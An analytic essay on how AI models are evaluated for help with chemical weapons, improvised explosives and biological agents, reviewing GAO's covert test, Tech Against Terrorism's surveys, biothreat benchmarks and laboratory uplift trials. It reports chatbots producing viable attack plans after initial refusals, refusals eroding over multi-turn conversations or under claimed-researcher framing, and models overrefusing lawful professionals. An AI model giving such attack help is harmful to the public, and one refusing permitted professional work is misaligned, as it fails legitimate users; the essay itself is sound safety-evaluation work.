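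An analyst could trust nearly every flag on the balanced test, but with the more realistic caseload, about 85% of flags would be false alarms. Each false alarm could cast unfounded suspicion on a company or a country. A published detection score would therefore need to come with an estimate of how rare real programmes are.

Public cases create another problem, because models have probably been trained on accounts of them. A model might recognise a famous programme from the names and dates without finding anything in the evidence. Evaluators could change the identifying details or use cases that became public after the model was trained, but the essay notes that confirmed cases are rare, so there may be too few new ones for a reliable score.

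The essay also claims that a detection test would contain no hazardous content and should be openly available. Such a test does not need instructions for making anything, but someone running a secret programme could learn from detailed results which signs a model tends to miss. There may therefore be reason to publish the scores and withhold the individual cases.

The author has only low-to-moderate confidence that a detection test would improve defenders' results. It would be worth trying if inspectors are going to rely on these tools anyway, since they need to know how often the tools give false alarms. But a good score would not make the model any safer to release, because the chemical knowledge that helps it recognise a weapons programme might also help someone trying to start one. A developer would still have to test for that separately.

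## Testing for help with improvised explosives

Information about bombs was available in books and on the internet long before chatbots existed, and experts interviewed by DW say a would-be terrorist can still find it fairly easily without AI. A correct answer from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of danger, because the user might have found the same answer with a search engine. Plenty of chemistry relevant to chemical weapons is public too, but the problem is greater for explosives, so tests for explosives especially need to measure how much the model adds to what is already public.

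### What a model adds to a search

*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a way to compare a model's answers with the results of a web search. Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. In July 2026 it published a pilot benchmark that uses this method. The testers used software to run equivalent web searches for each question and collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time. They then graded how far the model's answer went beyond this baseline.

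This is an easy way to get a baseline and much better than having none. But if the software is worse than a determined person at finding obscure material, the baseline will be too low and the model will look more helpful than it is. If the software searches better than a beginner would, the model will look less helpful than it is. Evaluators could check by asking a few people to search for harmless material of similar obscurity and comparing their results with the software's.

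In the pilot, which covered many kinds of terrorist activity, about a third of the answers gave usable help beyond an ordinary search. The 27 models fully refused 57% of requests. If those refusals contained no help, roughly three-quarters of the other answers gave more help than a search would. That is surprisingly high when so much of the material is public. Either the models add more than sceptics expect or the search baseline was too weak, and it isn't possible to tell which from the totals.

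Hadley also reports that 15 of the models gave at least one answer about CBRNE weapons that went beyond public information. He does not give a separate count for explosives, and the figure doesn't show how often the models gave such answers.

A trial with human participants would provide better evidence, but its result would depend heavily on how much time they had. This table gives invented figures for the share of participants who complete a harmless task that requires similar research.

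| Time allowed | Search only | Search and model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| 8 hours | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| 40 hours | 75% | 78% | 3 points |

In this example, the model mostly saves time. That might matter a great deal for someone acting on impulse, but very little for an organised group with months to prepare. An evaluator who tested only one time limit could report a large uplift or almost none for the same model, depending on the limit. In the last row, the public baseline is so strong that even a perfect model could add only 25 points.

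In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) are sceptical that it will, and argue that generative AI mainly offers terrorists efficiency. But they also write that it lets groups research targets and attack methods at a level that conventional search engines did not allow. Working faster and producing better research are different kinds of uplift, so a test should report them separately.

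Hadley has another answer to the objection that the information was all on the internet anyway. He thinks people who raise it imagine one crucial disclosure, whereas a chatbot can help by making many small corrections and taking the user's project seriously. This is plausible, and the non-scientific parts of revised chemical plans improved in Amazon's study, which mildly supports it. But extremists can also find encouragement on online forums. To measure how much of this kind of help a chatbot adds, evaluators would have to compare it with a forum as well as a search engine.

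### Attackers who used chatbots

Besides tests, real attacks offer some evidence. After a vehicle exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police said the man responsible had used ChatGPT while preparing. Federal authorities said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had also consulted an AI chat program.

The sheriff in Las Vegas called the use of AI a game-changer, while OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet. Both could be right if the chatbot saved the man time, but neither statement shows that AI made a difference. Showing that would require comparing what ChatGPT gave him with what he could have found without it.

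A car bomb that killed at least a dozen people in New Delhi in November 2025 raises the same difficulty. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) quotes Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a member of the group behind the attack had used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. Without ChatGPT, he would still have had YouTube and perhaps other, unreported sources.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant" in a plot or attack. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths, though that doesn't mean AI caused them. Such a count can establish that attackers use chatbots, but it will probably rise as chatbot use grows in general. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build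 missiles with its model's help.

Investigators with a suspect's chat logs and search history could get closer to an answer by checking whether he had already found the same information elsewhere, whether he acted on the chatbot's version, and whether that version corrected a mistake. They could publish their conclusions without publishing any of the questions.

### The GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, GAO investigators gave two consumer chatbots a bombing scenario. Both refused at first, then supplied information for plans that the GAO called largely viable. The investigators gave two other chatbots a scenario about the electrical grid. The GAO published the results on 18 November.

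The test had no comparison group. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected that the GAO could not measure uplift without a baseline. The chatbots produced their information in less than 12 hours, but nobody knows how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine.

It is also hard to tell how much of each plan came from a chatbot. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that the investigators built the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify where the details came from. In a future test, investigators could label the source of every part of a plan, and experts who had not seen the labels could rate the plan with and without the model's contributions.

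Experts judged the plans "viable" on paper, and their opinion is useful evidence but not an experimental result. The investigators relied on research, site visits and consultations, including one with a bomb squad commander, and none of the press accounts describes anyone building a device. According to IBTimes UK, the GAO changed some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. Some of the chatbots' output contained plain errors, such as inaccurate maps.

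The GAO ran the test only once on each chatbot. Two successes in two attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 16% to 100%, and the GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. This matters less for a safeguard evaluation than for an uplift study, because one success proves that safeguards can fail, though not how often.

The companies replied that their products have improved since the spring. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 of the responses in the test, and it generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives. This is encouraging, but the investigators had chosen their later questions based on an older model's answers. Someone talking to Astra would adapt to its answers, so replaying the old requests can't replace testing Astra in new conversations.

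Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, because the GAO withheld its prompts to avoid helping attackers. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify the findings but did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful material out of an AI system.

### The survey of 134 models

Tech Against Terrorism published a larger survey in October 2026. It ranked 134 models on 627 requests that a terrorist might make, and 81 of the models gave at least one complete answer. The National reports that another 51 gave useful advice and only two provisionally passed. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* identifies those two as Anthropic's.

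The questions cover attack planning, conventional weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the press coverage gives the share that concerned explosives, so the headline figures can't support a claim about explosives in particular. Like the GAO's test, the survey evaluates safeguards. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, it measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, "not whether a person could act on it".

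A model fails if it gives one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scores below 90 out of 100. The one-answer rule is defensible because one answer may be all that an attacker wants, but it is strict when there are hundreds of questions. If it applied to all 627, a model that gave such an answer to one request in 500 would have about a 71% chance of failing. So "three in five models failed" doesn't mean that the models answered three in five requests.

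Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a separate figure for explosives from the July pilot. Models refused about 80% of those requests, compared with only about a third for improvised chemical weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI have no capability threshold for explosives, but models in general seem to have learned to refuse requests about bombs. Hadley suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask.

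The 80% figure may rest on few questions. The pilot's nearly 2,500 responses covered 27 models and 26 kinds of misuse, an average of fewer than four responses per model for each kind. The testers worded requests in three ways, stating a harmful purpose, a research purpose or no purpose. If they divided the responses evenly and explosives were one of the 26 kinds, each model may have faced little more than one question about explosives, in three versions. Another question could have produced a noticeably different refusal rate.

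### Judging the whole conversation

The July pilot graded only one reply to each request, but real users carry on talking after the first reply. If a model refused 80% of requests and treated each one independently, someone who made five requests would get at least one answer about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). In practice, a first refusal may make a model more or less likely to refuse later requests, and evaluators can only find out which by testing whole conversations.

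Two models can have the same refusal rate even though one is far less safe. Suppose each refuses eight of the ten requests in a conversation. The first answers two harmless opening questions, recognises where the conversation is heading and refuses everything after that. The second refuses the first eight requests, then answers the two most dangerous. A better measure than the refusal rate would record how soon a model recognises harmful intent, how much useful information it has given by then, and whether it keeps refusing afterwards.

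Chatbots sometimes seem able to work out why a user is asking a question, at least when the user leaves clues, although Kevin Walsh, who led the GAO's work, told FedScoop that the technology can't currently do this. ASIS International describes tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, whose prompts hinted at a would-be attacker's motives. Eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, but Claude discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* includes a refusal from those tests in which the chatbot cited the pattern of the user's earlier questions as its reason.

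These tests concerned violent attacks in general, but evaluators could use the same method for explosives. They could also model their tests on the benchmark that the Christchurch Call Foundation is developing with Digital Public Square. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes how the organisation uses AI to simulate whole conversations that carry a risk of radicalisation.

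As in a chemical suite, each worrying conversation would need an innocent counterpart on the same subjects, such as one with a student researching the history of mining. OpenAI's document on how its models should behave directs them to refuse when the context suggests illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another context.

Evaluators should also record what the service does beyond the chatbot's replies, and when. During the GAO's work, two companies removed parts of the chat histories, though the auditors couldn't tell whether that was a safety measure or an error. Another company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. A suspension that late can't take back what the chatbot has already provided, but it might still give the company a reason to alert the police.

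### Wrongful refusals

Miners, demolition crews, teachers and bomb-disposal technicians all have lawful reasons to ask about explosives. Hadley treats every request in the July pilot as harmful, including those worded as research, so the pilot can't show whether a model that refuses reliably would also refuse a teacher's lawful question. Its ranking gives models credit for caution but doesn't penalize them for being too cautious.

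A suite could fill this gap with questions that people in each occupation ask. Practitioners would supply the questions and judge whether the answers were good enough to use, since they are more likely than AI evaluators to notice when an answer leaves out something the job requires. The results should stay separate for each occupation, because a general explanation might be enough for a teacher but of little use to a bomb-disposal technician.

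The hard part is deciding how much weight a model should give to what users claim about themselves. In the October survey, users who said they were terrorists got a usable response in just under 2% of cases, compared with 16.9% for those who said they were safety researchers. Hadley told The National that a model like this had been made "polite" but not safe.

He is right that anyone can type a false job title. But a model that ignored stated purposes altogether would have to treat a demolition engineer and a self-declared terrorist alike, so it would either refuse the engineer or help the terrorist. The stated purpose shouldn't matter for information that is harmless enough to give anyone. For more sensitive professional questions, a developer could require evidence of the user's occupation.

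Evaluators could test such an arrangement by asking the same question from an anonymous account, from an account whose user claims a relevant job, and from an account whose user's employer the company has verified. If the claimed and verified accounts get the same answers, verification adds nothing, because an attacker could make the same claim. If the verified account gets no more help than the anonymous one, the safeguard restricts the legitimate professionals it was supposed to exempt.

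### Whether a capability test is still needed

Hadley assumes that every leading model will eventually be capable of helping a terrorist, because the knowledge of chemistry that makes it useful also covers explosives. On that view, evaluators should concentrate on whether safeguards stop the model from helping. The public-information baseline strengthens his case. Developers train models on a great deal of public text, so models would probably soon answer nearly every question correctly on a quiz about explosives, and developers would learn little from the results.

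But recalling facts is only part of capability. A model may repeat public information correctly and still fail to detect that a user has misunderstood it, and a small model that runs on a phone may be much worse at this than a leading one. Without a capability evaluation, a developer can't tell whether a failed safeguard gives a user valuable help or only information they could have found in a minute. That difference should affect how many wrongful refusals the developer will accept.

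None of the tests described here is a dedicated capability evaluation for explosives. The GAO's test and the October survey measured safeguards. The July pilot compared models' answers with search results, but only when the models were willing to answer. WMDP-Chem measures knowledge, but it combines explosives and chemical weapons in one score. Developers or governments may have a private dedicated test. Hadley describes the US government's pre-release testing agreements with the main AI companies as covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so a test for conventional explosives might fall outside them.

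## Testing for help with non-transmissible biological agents

Current evaluations cover bacteria better than explosives, because researchers have already built a capability test for bacteria. Developers can also reuse parts of their existing biology tests, since some of the skills those tests measure apply to any disease-causing organism. A suite for non-transmissible agents would therefore need fewer new questions than one for explosives, as long as its designers can tell which existing questions are specific to viruses.

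### What a virus test measures

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which several developers use to measure how well a model can troubleshoot complex laboratory work with viruses. In the paper's version, each question had four to ten statements, and the model had to pick out all the true ones. Random guessing would succeed between one time in 16 and one time in 1,024, so even a modest score reflects real knowledge. The paper cites an earlier result in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

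This test covers practical laboratory advice about one kind of organism. How much of the test is useful for other agents depends on the type of question. The ratings in this table are judgements, because nobody has measured how useful it is for those agents.

| What the questions test | Useful for bacteria? | Useful for toxins? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading papers, charts and data | Yes | Yes |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Mostly | Partly |
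| General molecular biology | Mostly | Partly |
| Laboratory safety | Partly | Partly |
| Handling viruses in the laboratory | Very little | No |
| Viral genetics | No | No |
| Spread between people | Only for contagious bacteria | No |

A developer could fill much of the top half of the table with LAB-Bench, a general biology test that covers reading the literature, interpreting figures and finding faults in laboratory procedures. For the bottom half, the developer would need new questions from people who work with bacteria or toxins.

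Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on how far skills carry over. Ten people with little or no background in biology answered questions from several tests, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. With the models, they outscored experts on the virology test (27.7% to 22.2%) and on a test about working with human pathogens in general (41.3% to 31.0%). But they scored lower than experts on a test of general molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%), so their advantage in virology did not extend to all of biology.

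That comparison is weak because the molecular biology test had only 40 questions, so a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The experts also had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Still, the comparison and Beam's uneven results across biology tests are reasons not to assume that a model's virology score indicates its ability with bacteria.

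### From an attacker's tasks to test questions

Nemesys Insights, which also assessed Amazon's model, and a partner firm, Frontier Design Group, published the bacterial benchmark in three papers in December 2025. The first, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), criticizes most biosecurity tests for being long lists of unrelated questions. A model might get a seemingly reassuring score of 25% on such a list and still answer a cluster of questions that together explain how to complete one dangerous task.

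They also object that existing tests concentrate on sophisticated threats. A small group of extremists would probably choose a simpler agent than a state would, ask more basic questions and gain more from a model's help. Many of the questions an attacker faces, such as whether to attempt an attack at all, are not about biology.

The researchers therefore started from the attacker's tasks and worked down to the questions.

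| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Broad categories of activity | 9 |
| Parts of those categories | 27 |
| Tasks | 117 |
| Questions an attacker might have | 2,991 |
| Questions left after review | 1,361 |
| Candidate prompts | More than 7,000 |
| Prompts in the final benchmark | 1,010 |

Ten biosecurity experts drew up the categories and tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote the questions, because a beginner asks different things from a specialist. At least three people wrote questions for each task, and five wrote them for the tasks where the experts thought AI might help most.

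In the first review, the researchers removed duplicates, unclear questions and questions that people could easily answer without AI. They also set aside questions that apply to terrorism in general, for possible use in other tests. Those questions are just as relevant to chemical weapons and explosives, so all the teams could share one set instead of each writing its own.

In this scheme, a question is something an attacker wants to know, and a prompt is the exact wording typed into a model. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe three sources of prompts: a web-based writing exercise, red-teaming and existing benchmarks. After removing duplicates, they checked whether each prompt could reveal uplift by assessing how well traditional search tools could answer it. About one in seven candidate prompts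 remained after this and the final quality checks.

A prompt could pass the search check because its answer is not on the web, requires more analysis than simple searches allow, or would take hours to find, or because the search returns something inaccurate. Gathering scattered information saves the user a few hours, but a model that supplies an answer missing from the web may tell them something they could not otherwise have learned.

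Zhang and colleagues' study shows how much a test's result depends on what the comparison group can find. On one long virology task, they gave every participant the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%, so access to AI brought no measurable benefit. Bacteria with a long history in weapons research have a large published record, so tests involving them especially need a careful baseline for what people can find by searching without AI.

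One version of the benchmark leaves the name of the bacterium blank, so evaluators can run the same prompts on different bacteria. However, the researchers checked each prompt against web searches using one particular bacterium. If an evaluator substitutes a better-documented one, a web search might be enough to answer the prompt.

A bacterial benchmark also differs slightly from a benchmark for non-transmissible agents. The pilot used the bacteria that cause anthrax, tularaemia and plague, but plague can spread between people, while some viruses, such as rabies, hardly ever spread that way. An evaluator who wants a score for non-transmissible agents would have to sort results by how the disease spreads, which the blank version makes fairly easy.

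### What the pilot found

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the benchmark on one unnamed open model. They took steps to reduce refusals, and the model declined only 8.1% of the prompts. Fifteen experts in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations then rated the answers from 0 to 10 on several measures. The researchers used a rating of 6 as a cautious threshold and 8 as a more tolerant one.

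| Measure | Average rating | Answers at 6 or above | Answers at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Danger if made public | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three together | – | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Most answers were accurate, but fewer than half were detailed enough to meet even the lower threshold for completeness. A multiple-choice test would have measured only accuracy, making the model look more dangerous than the experts judged it to be. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that the model poses a relatively low biosecurity risk.

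The experts' ratings are only indirect evidence of uplift because they assess the model's answers, and nobody attempted a task with or without the model. The researchers infer uplift from the earlier search check, reasoning that the model must add something if it can answer a prompt that a search engine couldn't easily answer. That inference is reasonable for the prompts as originally checked, but less so for those where the pilot used a different bacterium.

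Some of the published numbers also need correcting. The paper reports 942 answers, but it also reports that 124 answers, or 10.1% of the total, exceeded the lower threshold on a combined risk score, which implies a total of about 1,228. On a looser measure, which counts an answer if it is either dangerous or both accurate and complete, the paper gives 47.6% overall but between 76% and 94% for each of the nine categories. The overall figure can't be lower than every category figure. The 47.6% is consistent with the other results, so the category figures are probably wrong.

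The model's final grade matters more because the researchers suggest that developers could use such grades to decide whether to release a model. They give the model a B+ at the cautious threshold, averaging a C and two As. But the conversion table in the paper's appendix turns the same percentages into an F and two Bs, which average about a C. The researchers seem to have swapped the table's two columns, either in the appendix or when they calculated the grades. In their example rule, developers would withhold a model with a cautious grade of C or lower, so the order of the columns would determine whether this model passes.

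The results also don't fully address the researchers' first objection to other tests, because they include scores for the nine categories but not for the 117 tasks. The 124 most worrying answers could be spread evenly, with about one for each task, or concentrated in a dozen tasks, with about ten for each. If they were concentrated, the model might be able to guide someone through a whole task. Evaluators could publish how concentrated the answers were without naming the tasks.

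### Where toxins belong

Toxins do not fit well into either a biological or a chemical suite. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, Batalis's report for the US-based Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts them as biological threats alongside disease-causing organisms, while treaties cover them as both biological and chemical weapons. Someone interested in a toxin might rely on biology, chemistry or both. Toxins do not replicate, so questions about infection and spread do not apply to them, and some of the prompts in the bacterial benchmark would make no sense with a toxin's name in the blanks.

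One solution is to assign toxins to a single suite, so that one team is responsible for them and each result counts once. But that team may write only the questions that occur to people in its own field. Suppose a model can answer 30% of the toxin questions biologists would write and 80% of those chemists would write. If biologists run the suite and never consult a chemist, they will report 30% and miss how much better the model does on the chemists' questions.

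Testing toxins in both suites would reveal the 80%, but averaging the two scores to get 55% would be misleading. A user who gets enough help from chemistry doesn't also need help from biology, so the higher score is a better guide to the risk. Duplicate testing also takes up the time of two sets of experts.

The third solution is to drop the weapon labels and organise tests by ability, such as interpreting measurements or finding the fault in a procedure. No toxin could then fall between two suites, because weapon type would no longer divide them. For policy, Batalis similarly recommends starting by understanding the process that leads to harm in each scenario and then looking for places to intervene.

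Developers set their thresholds for weapons, so if a test suite were organised by ability, someone would still have to decide what a score of 70% at finding faults in procedures means for toxins. Ability also varies with the subject. A model that explains failed virus experiments well may be worse at explaining failed chemical ones, so the suite would still need enough questions about toxins to check for such differences.

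The team for non-transmissible agents should probably keep toxins, with chemists writing and marking a fixed share of the questions. Each question would have two labels, one for the kind of agent and one for the ability it tests. The chemical team could then look up the results for the toxin questions that draw on chemistry without running them again. The bacterial benchmark already links every prompt to a task, so adding a second label would be a small change.

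### What the suite would contain

The suite could have five parts:

- **General laboratory reasoning.** Evaluators could take these questions from existing biology tests and use the results for viruses as well.
- **Practical work with non-transmissible organisms.** These questions would resemble those in the Virology Capabilities Test, but bacteriologists and other specialists would write them.
- **Toxins.** Biologists and chemists would write this part together, and evaluators would report it separately.
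- **Planning.** A set of general questions would serve every weapons suite, with a small supplement specific to biological agents.
- **Safeguards.** As in the other suites, each worrying request would have a legitimate counterpart, such as one from a hospital microbiologist, a vet or a doctor who uses a toxin as a medicine.

Evaluators disagree about whether to name real agents in the practical questions. Many benchmarks use harmless relatives instead, which makes the questions safer to share. Ackerman and colleagues argue that this can give misleading results, because models learn about real agents and their substitutes from different material. There is generally less public information about laboratory work with a dangerous bacterium than with a common one, but more about its history as a weapon. A model could therefore answer questions about the real agent better or worse than questions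 about its substitute.

They add that naming real agents is less hazardous in their benchmark than in others because theirs doesn't include reference answers. This makes the questions safer, but the tested model's replies could still be dangerous. A suite could use harmless substitutes in most of its questions and keep a small restricted set about real agents, to check periodically that models score about the same on both.

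### One biological score or two

Most developers report biological risk as a single category. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, Reflection rates Beam "Limited" for biological weapons as a whole, meaning that the model does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open models. A reader can't tell whether Reflection would have given the same rating for non-transmissible agents alone.

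One serious objection to splitting the score in two is that many of the skills are the same. A model that reads data well will do so for both anthrax and influenza, so two scores would partly measure the same thing twice.

Second, each score would rest on fewer questions, so it would be noisier. This table shows 95% margins of error for a model that gets half the questions right, if evaluators divide the questions equally.

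| Questions in total | Margin on the single score | Margin on each half | Margin on the gap between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,010 | ±3 points | ±4 points | ±6 points |
| 300 | ±6 points | ±8 points | ±11 points |
| 40 | ±15 points | ±22 points | ±31 points |

With 1,010 questions, a split costs very little. With 40, the gap between the two scores would mean almost nothing unless it was enormous.

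These two problems make each other worse. Testers call the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between models the *reliability* of a test. If two halves are equally reliable and their scores are equally spread out, the reliability of the gap between them is

(a − r) ÷ (1 − r),

where a is the reliability of each half and r is the correlation between them. Suppose that each half has a reliability of 0.9, which is good, and that they correlate at 0.73, the average that one study found between general benchmarks. The reliability of the gap is then only 0.63, so more than a third of the apparent differences between models in that gap would be noise. The more the skills overlap, the less the gap means.

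A developer mainly needs to know whether a model has become dangerous with a particular kind of agent, and a single score can hide that. Suppose a biological test has 240 questions about transmissible agents and 60 about non-transmissible ones. A new model gets half of the transmissible questions right, the same as its predecessor, but improves from 30% to 60% on the non-transmissible ones. Its overall score rises only from 46% to 52%.

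The single score rises from 46% to 52%. The margin of error for comparing two models on 300 questions is about eight points, so the developer could dismiss this six-point rise as chance. The separate score has a larger margin of error, about 17 points, but its rise of 30 points exceeds that margin.

Separate scores would also let a developer set a stricter threshold for transmissible agents, which can do much more harm, without having to treat a small increase in a model's ability to help with toxins as equally serious.

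Because the skills overlap, evaluators could report three scores instead of two, one for general laboratory reasoning, one for questions specific to transmissible agents, and one for questions specific to non-transmissible agents. Toxins would get a separate score within the non-transmissible category if there were enough questions. Partial credit would reduce the noise. Zhang and colleagues already use a version of it, counting how many choices a person would have to add or remove to reach the correct answer.

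A developer should still publish the overall score and the number of questions behind each part of it. A developer with only 40 questions would do better to write more before splitting the score. If the two specific scores rose and fell together over a long series of models, there would be little reason to keep measuring both.

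## Measuring assistance without making a weapon

A test is valid if it measures what its users want to know. Evaluators of weapons risk want to know whether a model would help an attacker succeed, but they can't responsibly let volunteers build a weapon to find out. Every test therefore measures something else, and its users need an argument that connects the result to the real risk.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that getting information is only one step toward causing physical harm, and that nobody had a detailed theory, or much data, on how better information would affect the other steps. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also called AI's real-world effect on weapons unclear, partly because of bans on testing. Models now score much higher on knowledge tests, but those scores still don't show how AI affects the later steps.

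### What each substitute leaves out

This table ranks the usual substitutes, starting with the one that leaves out most of an attacker's work.

| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recall questions | Whether the model knows relevant facts | Reasoning, the user, practical work |
| Open problems | Whether the model can work out an answer | The user, practical work |
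| Written plans graded by experts | What a person can produce on paper with the model | Practical work |
| Harmless laboratory work | Whether a person can do practical work with the model's help | Equipping a laboratory, avoiding detection, the dangerous material itself |

The tests lower in the table are closer to the real risk, but slower and less precise. A laboratory trial takes months and may produce only a few successes.

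Some question sets look more practical than they are. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They point out that ProtocolQA, which OpenAI still uses in an open-ended version, requires models to find errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory procedures. A real attacker could look up the correct version.

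OpenAI has also tried to write questions that only experienced people can answer. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice set about things people learn by trying a procedure themselves. Every model in the comparison scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. These questions are harder than textbook ones, but they can't measure skills that nobody can put into words, because the answers have to be written out as options.

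Answers to open-ended problems have to be graded. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried using software for this in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study. One difficulty was the order of steps, since an answer can contain every correct step in an order that would fail.

When experts grade plans, as in Amazon's study, the grades reflect the user's choices as well as the model's answers, but readers need to be able to interpret the scale. In its trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic measured uplift as a multiple of the internet group's score, which was 25%. Ho and Berg observe that a threshold of five times that score would be 125%. Anthropic did not say whether the scale went that high.

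### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of hands-on work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person could spend up to 156 hours in an equipped laboratory.

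The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core workflow. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and the people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
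| Grew cells to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The internet group did slightly better on the main measure, but two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The internet group had five successes, and the AI group would have needed 13, a rate of about 17%, for the difference to be statistically significant on the researchers' test.

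The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a trial needs far more people when success is rare. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% on the usual two-sided test, but only about 42 in each group to detect a doubling from 30% to 60%.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5%. This is a better use of the data than counting nine successes, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

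The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An attacker who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve, so progress is worth measuring even when almost nobody completes the task. It would be a mistake to report the 5.2% and 6.6% as proof that AI doesn't help, or the 1.42 as proof that it does.

AI still seems to help much less in the laboratory than in computer-based tasks. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a piece about this gap by one of the laboratory trial's authors. Participants in that trial could use OpenAI's o3, which had already outperformed most expert virologists at troubleshooting.

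The way people used the models may explain part of the gap. Virologists wrote the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so poor use of the models doesn't fully explain the result.

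The internet group is another possible source of error because its members may also use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants can use a chatbot after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices, and only four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional use. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

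Even a precise result would have to be translated into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One way to get that answer is to assume that people like the trial's participants account for a quarter of the risk, since 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2.

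The participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much current models would help, although its lessons about study design still hold.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

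On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the internet group completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory check confirmed the product for three people in the AI group and two in the internet group. With five people in each group, only a gap of at least four successes would have been statistically significant. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups.

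The researchers learned more from watching participants, which revealed two problems that a test without a user would have missed. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants using o1 complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down.

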